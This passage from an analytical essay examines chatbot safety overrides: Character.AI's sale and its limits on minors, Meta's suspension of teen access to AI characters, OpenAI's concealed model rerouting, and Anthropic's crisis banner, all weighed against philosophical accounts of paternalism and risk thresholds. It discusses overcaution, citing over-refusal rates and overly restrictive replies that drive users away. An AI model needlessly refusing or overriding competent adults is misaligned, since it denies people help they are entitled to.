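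Forty state attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy two days after the filing. They objected that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that users could get around them or a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states also wanted any sale to include protections for children (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). A new owner in need of revenue could undo a measure that works.

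On 2 December Character.AI announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, had won the auction for the app with a bid worth more than $32 million. According to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, the venture fund Octave backs the buyer. A judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

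In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company described the buyer as committed to its high safety and privacy standards but did not say whether the buyer would keep open-ended chat closed to minors. Infobae reports that the states had objected in November that the purchase contract did not oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or data deletion requests. California's new rules for children's chatbots will apply to any owner from July 2027, but they are not a general ban on chat.

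The company also promised not to transfer any under-18 user's account to the buyer. This protects teenagers' private conversations, but teenagers who stayed for Stories will presumably lose their accounts and saved chats when the sale closes, which would be their second loss in 13 months.

### Meta's changes for teenagers

Meta first changed what its chatbots could write. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. It then announced that its chatbots would no longer discuss sensitive topics with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*.

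To apply that rule, Meta's software has to classify each conversation. If a 15-year-old asks about a character's diet in a novel she is reading for school, the software has to classify the question as being about literature or eating disorders.

In mid-October Meta restricted teenagers' Instagram accounts by default to content suitable for a PG-13 film. On 17 October it previewed controls that would let parents turn off all of their child's chats with AI characters or block particular characters. Parents would also get "insights" into the subjects their children discussed, but not the full chats, Fortune reports. Meta planned to introduce the controls early in 2026 in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, according to Nolan.

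A parent can learn more from such summaries than from ChatGPT's alerts. The summaries might reveal a growing attachment before it becomes a crisis, but also subjects that a teenager has good reason to keep private.

Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters before it had delivered these controls. On 23 January 2026 it announced that the suspension would begin in the "coming weeks" across all its apps and last until an updated version was ready. It covered everyone who had given Meta a teenage birthday and, according to the Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026), users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age prediction software. Teenagers could still use Meta's general AI assistant, with protections for their age.

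Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge that the company was already developing new characters for adults and teenagers and did not want to build the parental controls twice. That explains why the controls were late, but not why Meta removed teenagers' access to the old characters in the meantime while keeping them available to adults. Most likely, Meta no longer thought it acceptable to offer the characters to teenagers without parental controls, although Vogel did not say this.

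The timing of two trials suggests, but does not prove, that legal pressure contributed to the suspension. Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' alleged harms to children, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). Another trial, in a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general, was to begin in early February. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about its chatbots out of that case, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026).

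Meta gave users less time to prepare than Character.AI had. It did not give an exact date, and its announcement did not mention a shrinking daily limit. Landymore notes in *Meta Just Quietly Admitted a Major Defeat on AI* that Meta announced the change by updating its October post about parental controls, which few teenagers are likely to have read. Halpern's warning applied to Meta's users too, though perhaps to fewer of them, because people generally open Instagram or WhatsApp for reasons other than talking to chatbots.

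By late 2026, Meta's suspension of teenagers' access to its characters, which it called temporary, had lasted most of a year. Meta does not appear to have announced an end to the suspension or a date for one. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* that the company agreed in August to extensive changes to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. Independent researchers do not seem to have tested how well the suspension works, and Meta has apparently not published how many users its age prediction excluded.

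### More weight on the judgement of age

Barring a whole age group from a feature spares a company many difficult decisions about content. If a 15-year-old cannot chat with characters, Character.AI does not have to decide whether her sad message describes her own feelings or is part of a story. The ban also addresses harms that build up slowly, which a check on single messages can miss.

A ban also denies access to teenagers whom the chats did not harm. Common Sense Media advises against Character.AI for anyone under 18. It acknowledges that such a companion might ease loneliness, but considers the evidence shaky. A ban treats a teenager who practised writing dialogue for an hour a week like one who spent every night with a chatbot she loved. To treat them differently, a company would have to examine their conversations and make the judgements about content that a ban avoids.

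A mistake about age has larger consequences under a ban. If ChatGPT's router misclassifies one message, it can still classify the next correctly. An adult whom Character.AI's model misclassifies as a minor loses access to the service's main function until they correct the error. With 18 million adult users, an illustrative error rate of 1 per cent would shut out 180,000 of them. A minor misclassified as an adult keeps full access.

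Meta combines both methods, with content rules for its assistant and a ban on minors using its characters. Both depend on the same judgement of age. If Meta mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, she can use the characters and presumably also gets the assistant's adult answers. ChatGPT's distress routing does not depend on age, so it could still respond if she wrote about suicide there. A company that bans minors from a feature therefore still needs safeguards for the remaining users, because some of them will be minors.

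Age checks also matter to the sale of Character.AI, because the company has promised to keep the accounts of users under 18 from the buyer. Its announcement did not explain how it would identify those users. According to the states' filing, US users had registered more than 2.1 million accounts with a stated age under 18, out of more than 21 million. Those accounts are easy to exclude, but if a 15-year-old signed up as a 25-year-old and the age model did not identify her as a minor, the buyer would receive her conversations along with those of adults.

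## When overriding users is justified, and whether scale matters

OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta all overrode some users' choices, mostly for those users' own good. Philosophers call this *paternalism* and have long disagreed about when it is acceptable. Much depends on whether the user was able to make the choice themselves at the time, and on how sure the company is that they weren't.

### What makes an override paternalistic

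In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will benefit them. He counts withholding information that someone has a right to as a clear case of interference. By that standard, OpenAI interfered twice with the subscribers it rerouted in September 2025, by changing the model and by not telling them. Because those subscribers didn't know about the change, OpenAI couldn't treat their silence as consent.

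The condition about motive is harder to apply because companies rarely have only one motive. OpenAI was facing a wrongful-death suit and had reason to protect itself as well as its users. If it acted partly to protect itself, routing may fall outside Dworkin's strict definition, but it is also harder to defend, because OpenAI can't claim to have acted purely for the user's sake. Overrides meant to protect other people, such as blocking instructions for a weapon, are not paternalistic and need a different defence.

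John Stuart Mill set out the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). In his best-known example, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the officer may only warn him, because only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

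*Soft paternalism* allows interference only when a choice may not be informed or voluntary. *Hard paternalism* sometimes allows it even when the person understands the danger and has chosen freely. Joel Feinberg, the best-known defender of the soft view, would let the state prevent self-harming conduct only when it is substantially involuntary, or when "temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary or not", as quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* reports his view that harm to oneself is never a good reason for a criminal ban if the choice is voluntary enough.

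Feinberg was writing about criminal law, but his question still applies to chatbot companies. Although a company can't imprison anyone, it has power over users who can't vote it out.

Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. Suppose a widow wants to feel less alone and has picked a model that encourages her to avoid her friends. OpenAI could say that rerouting her serves her own aim. But if she values her attachment to GPT-4o for its own sake, and OpenAI reroutes her because it considers such attachments unhealthy, it is overruling her about what is worth having. OpenAI's category of "emotional reliance" could cover both situations, though the second kind of interference is much harder to defend.

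### A crisis, a bad day and a teenager

A man who tells ChatGPT that he has counted his pills may well be in the state Mill described, so even a soft paternalist can accept switching him to a model that handles such conversations better. Dworkin also argues that we would all agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide, because we know that any of us can become depressed. That agreement covers finding out whether the man is depressed and trying to help him, but not supervising him indefinitely.

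Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, recommend that when a chatbot detects signs of a crisis, it should ask the person directly how much danger they are in and respond in proportion.

Suppose a woman, a competent adult, vents to the model she picked, writing that she hates her manager and could scream. The classifier may not immediately be able to tell her from someone in danger, so a soft paternalist could accept one unusually careful reply. Once she has made clear that she is venting, that uncertainty is gone, and only a hard paternalist could defend switching models again. ChatGPT's router gave users no reliable way to establish this.

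Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave, lets users who only want to vent turn off suggestions of professional help if there are no signs of risk.

The same woman could be in real danger a month later. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, treats vulnerability as a product of particular circumstances, not a fixed trait. That is a reason to judge each conversation as it happens, as ChatGPT's router did, and to be wary of labelling an account holder as fragile.

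The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that Mill's principle did not extend to "children and persons under age". The burden of proof, which for an adult of sound mind falls on whoever wants to interfere, shifts for a child to whoever objects. OpenAI therefore needs less evidence of harm to restrict a 14-year-old than to restrict an adult.

Young people mature gradually, however. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, notes that the limits of confidentiality and permissible intervention differ between children, adolescents and adults, and between legal systems. Kaveladze and colleagues apply their proposals to adults and older adolescents, and want stricter safeguards for younger children. A company that uses the same rules for everyone from 13 to 17 will probably be too strict with some or too lenient with others.

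Mill's exception covers minors, not adults whom software mistakes for minors. A 30-year-old man placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT has all the rights of an adult, and OpenAI is restricting him to protect somebody else. Dworkin calls paternalism *impure* when it restricts more people than it protects, and every override that relies on an imperfect classifier is impure in this sense. OpenAI can't justify the limits to this man as being for his own good, so he needs a quick way to have them lifted.

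### The case for automatic overrides, and the replies

The main argument for automatic overrides is that death is permanent, while an unexpected reply from another model usually causes only a moment's annoyance. People in crisis also may not ask for help, and a service that waits for a clear request will miss those who don't. According to *Between Help and Harm*, they often look for methods of self-harm in indirect terms, as though they only wanted information.

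Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that develops guidance for the AI industry, points out that millions of people rely on chatbots as their main or only mental health support, and that many of them are undiagnosed or have never been treated. If they are in distress, there may be nobody else to notice.

One reply is that an override can wrong someone even when it helps them. Kantian philosophers object that overruling an adult's decision treats her merely as a means to her own good. Jonathan Parry reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property (summarised in LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)*, 2026). If he is right, the woman complaining about her manager has a grievance even if the substitute model gave her better advice. The argument is much weaker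 for the man with the pills, because his competence is in doubt.

The other reply is that the asymmetry may not hold. Being treated as a possible suicide case can feel like a stigma, and people who feel judged may stop talking. Kaveladze and colleagues give the example of a teenager who describes her distress for the first time, receives a standard helpline message and takes it as a dismissal, which discourages her from seeking help again. *Adaptive Capitulation* cites earlier research suggesting that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or find ways around the restriction. If overrides silence some people who are at risk, they can also lead to deaths, so pointing out that death is irreversible does not settle the argument.

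Supporters of safety routing can answer part of this. Kaveladze and colleagues mainly criticise chatbots that refuse to engage or offer only a helpline number, whereas a rerouted conversation continues. Their article also cites a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. The article proposes legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines. Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot and employs or has employed several of the authors, could benefit from that protection, so independent evidence would be useful too.

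A switch can still be harmful even if the conversation continues. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend. A sudden change to an authoritative helper could be jarring, but a crisis intervention from the alien would be just as inappropriate. They do not claim to have solved this problem, and want users and clinicians to help design a solution.

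Secretly switching a user to another model is much harder to defend than switching her openly, because secrecy doesn't improve the substitute model's reply. The best excuse for secrecy is that a notice might upset a user by telling her that software has classified her as ill. OpenAI could avoid most of that harm with neutral wording.

People may also mind losing control more than being helped. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 people reacted to AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. Reactions to everyday tasks are weak evidence of what people would want in a crisis, but these findings are consistent with the complaints of ChatGPT subscribers, who mostly asked for a notice or an opt-out.

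### How sure a company needs to be

A company rarely knows whether a flagged user is in danger, so it has to decide how likely the danger must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is real. Let *H* be the harm that the override prevents in a real case, and *C* the cost it imposes in a mistaken one. The expected benefit is *pH* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, so the override is worth making when:

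*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, and therefore:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is 20 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If concealment or a difficult appeal raises *C* to 5, the threshold rises to 5/25, or 20 per cent. These values are only illustrative, but they show how much the design of an override matters. In the base-rate example, about 12 per cent of the users flagged by the least precise classifier were at risk. That is enough to justify a mild, open override, which needs about 5 per cent, but not one that is concealed or hard to appeal, which needs 20 per cent.

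The classifier will give some flagged users a higher probability than others, and a company should leave alone those whose probability falls below the threshold, even if the average of 12 per cent is above it.

*H* is also easy to overestimate, because it is the harm that the override *prevents*, which is much less than the harm of a death. If a death is 20,000 times as bad as a mistaken switch, but switching models prevents only one death in every 1,000 real cases, then *H* is 20. If it prevents one in 10,000, *H* is 2 and the threshold rises to 33 per cent. If switching drives away more people at risk than it helps, *H* is negative and no degree of certainty justifies the override. OpenAI does not appear to have published what happened to the people it rerouted, so it is unclear which of these figures is closest.

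The formula also works for stronger measures. Alerting a parent may prevent more harm than switching the user to another model, but a mistaken alert also does far more harm than a mistaken switch. OpenAI therefore needs a separate threshold for each measure.

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor who can treat a patient immediately or run a test first, and derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat above the upper one.

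A chatbot's equivalent of a test is to ask the user directly. Suppose that the harm of asking is 0.1 per person, that 80 per cent of those in danger answer honestly, and that nobody who is safe claims to be in danger. If *H* is 20 and *C* is 1, asking is better than doing nothing when the probability of danger is above about 0.6 per cent, and better than switching immediately when it is below 18 per cent. A question that does little harm can therefore reach many people whose danger is too uncertain to warrant an override, and spare others an unnecessary one. A soft paternalist would also favour asking, since the user's own answer decides what happens next.

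A Kantian would still object that enough benefit could outweigh any amount of disrespect. Including disrespect in *C* only partly answers this, because a large enough *H* can still outweigh *C*. It is safer to apply the formula only when there is real doubt whether the person can choose for themselves, and to leave competent adults alone once that doubt is gone.

### Why the number of users cancels out

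OpenAI needs to be only as sure as a small company before it acts, even though a small error rate affects millions of people when a service has hundreds of millions of users. If *N* is the number of flagged cases, the total benefit of overriding is *NpH* and the total harm is *N*(1 − *p*)*C*. Dividing both by *N* gives the same threshold as before. More users mean more false alarms, but also more people in danger whom the override could help.

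*Claude's Constitution* contains similar reasoning. Anthropic wants Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to choose the best policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm people. It should grant other requests even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little harm with the answer. The decision depends on the share of senders who are dangerous and how much harm they could do, not on the number of senders.

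Scale may even weaken the case for caution. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) imagines a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks that is reasonable for a single decision. But over 100 independent emergencies, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 under the cautious policy, and has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Someone setting the policy for all 100 emergencies should therefore choose the option that saves more people on average.

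A counsellor with one client might likewise intervene at a 1 per cent risk, just in case. If a company did the same in a million conversations, with *H* at 20 and *C* at 1, it would prevent 200,000 units of harm and cause 990,000. OpenAI's staff have said that they prefer a false alarm to a missed case. That preference is sensible up to a point, but it doesn't justify intervening however small the risk.

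Thoma also sees a drawback in designers imposing one attitude to risk on people who may reasonably hold different ones, in matters those people used to decide for themselves. She adds that a setting is paternalistic only if the choice properly belonged to the user. OpenAI could argue that safety decisions never belonged to users, but it had sold subscribers a choice of models, which made that choice at least partly theirs.

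### What scale does change

Thoma's result depends on the cases being independent, but cases handled by the same classifier are not. If 1,000 counsellors each misjudge some clients, their mistakes will differ, whereas a fault in ChatGPT's classifier affects everyone who writes in the way that triggers it.

Suppose OpenAI believes there is a three-in-four chance that 12 per cent of its flags are real, and a one-in-four chance that only 2 per cent are. On average, a flagged case has a 9.5 per cent chance of being real, well above the 5 per cent threshold. But if the lower estimate is right, the system does more harm than good, and adding users multiplies the harm instead of averaging it out. Adding users doesn't change the threshold, but it gives OpenAI much more reason to find out which estimate is right.

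Absolute numbers also matter because designing a notice or an appeal page takes roughly the same work for 800 users as for 800 million, so a larger company can do far more good with that work. Eight million false alarms a week might be justified by the help the system gives people, but a company that causes that many has few excuses for not building a decent remedy.

Totals can also hide which users the errors affect. If the same grieving or neurodivergent people trigger the classifier week after week, each of them is harmed much more than by a single odd reply. Thoma notes a related weakness in standard expected value theory, which ignores how fairly risks are distributed.

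A mistake also does more harm when the user has few alternatives. Someone with an overcautious friend can talk to another friend, but a person whose only support is ChatGPT may have nobody else. She could try another chatbot, but Partnership on AI warns that products detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways, so she can't easily find one that suits her. This raises both *C* and the threshold for her.

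A company with so many users also influences what people regard as normal. Anthropic asks Claude to be careful about promoting its own views because small nudges, repeated across so many conversations, could affect society. OpenAI's view of a healthy attachment could have a similar effect if it became the standard one. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about designing AI to help people flourish, raises the question of who has the standing to define flourishing, and lists individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates. A large user base does not give OpenAI that standing, but it is a reason to involve outsiders in deciding when support becomes dependence.

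Scale has one clear advantage, which is faster learning. If clinicians read a random sample of 10,000 flagged conversations and found that 12 per cent had been flagged correctly, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. With 100 conversations, it would be about 6 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 18 per cent. A small company may therefore not know whether its overrides meet its own threshold. OpenAI could find out, but its reviewers would have to read private conversations, so it would need to limit the sample and protect the people in it.

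### What staging, notice and reversal can repair

A staged rollout limits the damage from a shared fault, but it also delays protection for everyone else. On the same two estimates, a one-week trial on 1 per cent of users that showed which was right would be worth the delay only if OpenAI would otherwise have left a bad system running for about seven more weeks. That is quite possible when nobody is measuring errors, but a company that checks its results closely could reasonably move faster. It could also protect most users immediately and keep a small random group without the safeguard for comparison, though it would have to justify withholding it from that group.

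A small trial can measure how often a classifier raises false alarms and how people react to them, but it is unlikely to show whether an override prevents suicides, because too few suicides would occur in a small group to detect a difference.

Telling users about a switch lowers *C* because the switch is no longer concealed. It also helps the company find out what *C* is, since people can report a mistaken switch only if they know about it. A company can learn about the cases it missed from lawsuits and news reports. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was tuning thresholds because its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious content was. If users rarely notice false alarms, the company will hear mostly about misses and may keep making its classifier more sensitive without learning how false alarms affect users.

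Easy reversal lowers *C* further, but it still takes some effort. Philosophers and economists who study *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open, often recommend a default that people can opt out of. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes the objection that people must give up time and attention to get their full choice back. An adult who has to photograph his face or find his passport gives up considerably more.

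People in crisis could also use an off switch for safety routing, but OpenAI could let adults decide while they are well. A subscriber could specify how ChatGPT should respond if she ever seems to be in danger, and any later change could take effect after a day's delay. Some employers similarly ask staff to commit in advance to putting part of a future pay rise into their pensions. The woman who vents about her manager could then decline to be rerouted, and OpenAI could rely on her consent instead of guessing what she would have agreed to.

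None of these measures helps the people the classifier misses. They also can't restore the trust of a teenager who has stopped confiding in anyone, or take back what her parents learned from an alert. OpenAI should therefore set a higher threshold for interventions with such lasting effects, however well it handles complaints afterwards.

### Anthropic's crisis banner

Claude has a less intrusive safeguard. When a conversation touches on suicide, self-harm or emotional distress, a banner may appear with links to crisis services. A detection system separate from Claude triggers the banner, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. The banner does not change the model, so it is not an override by the definition used here, and is like warning the man about the bridge in Mill's example rather than seizing him.

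The user can dismiss the banner, and nothing she does with it affects her account. Depending on her country, it can direct her to a helpline by phone, text or chat. Anthropic also links to the website of the non-profit Koko, where she can take about five minutes to make a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through dangerous moments. Neither Koko nor the helplines can see her conversations with Claude.

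Anthropic shows the banner to many people who don't need it because it would rather do that than miss someone who does. Its suicide and self-harm protocol covers people who want advice on helping someone else, as well as fiction with significant themes of suicide. A novelist writing about suicide might therefore see the banner, but she can close it and keep working with the same model.

A mistaken banner does less harm than a mistaken rerouting, but the banner may also help less, because someone in danger can close it. If *C* falls from 1 to 0.1 and *H* falls from 20 to 2, the threshold is still about 5 per cent. Anthropic can therefore justify showing the banner on weaker evidence than OpenAI needs to reroute a message only if the harm falls by a larger proportion than the benefit. That seems likely, since the banner interrupts so little, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how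 many people use the links or whether they are safer afterwards.

The banner's timing is another weakness, because after one appears, Claude does not show another for about two hours. If the novelist dismisses a banner at eleven and writes about her own despair at midnight, she will not see another, and her safety will depend on how Claude replies.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that showed a clear risk, and refused only 0.075 per cent of harmless requests on related subjects. In longer simulated conversations, it responded appropriately 86 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had both models continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 scored 91 per cent and Opus 4.1 scored 36 per cent. Anthropic ran these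 tests itself, on models it has since replaced, and measured Claude's replies without the banner. It does not appear to have published a false-positive or false-negative rate for the classifier that triggers the banner.
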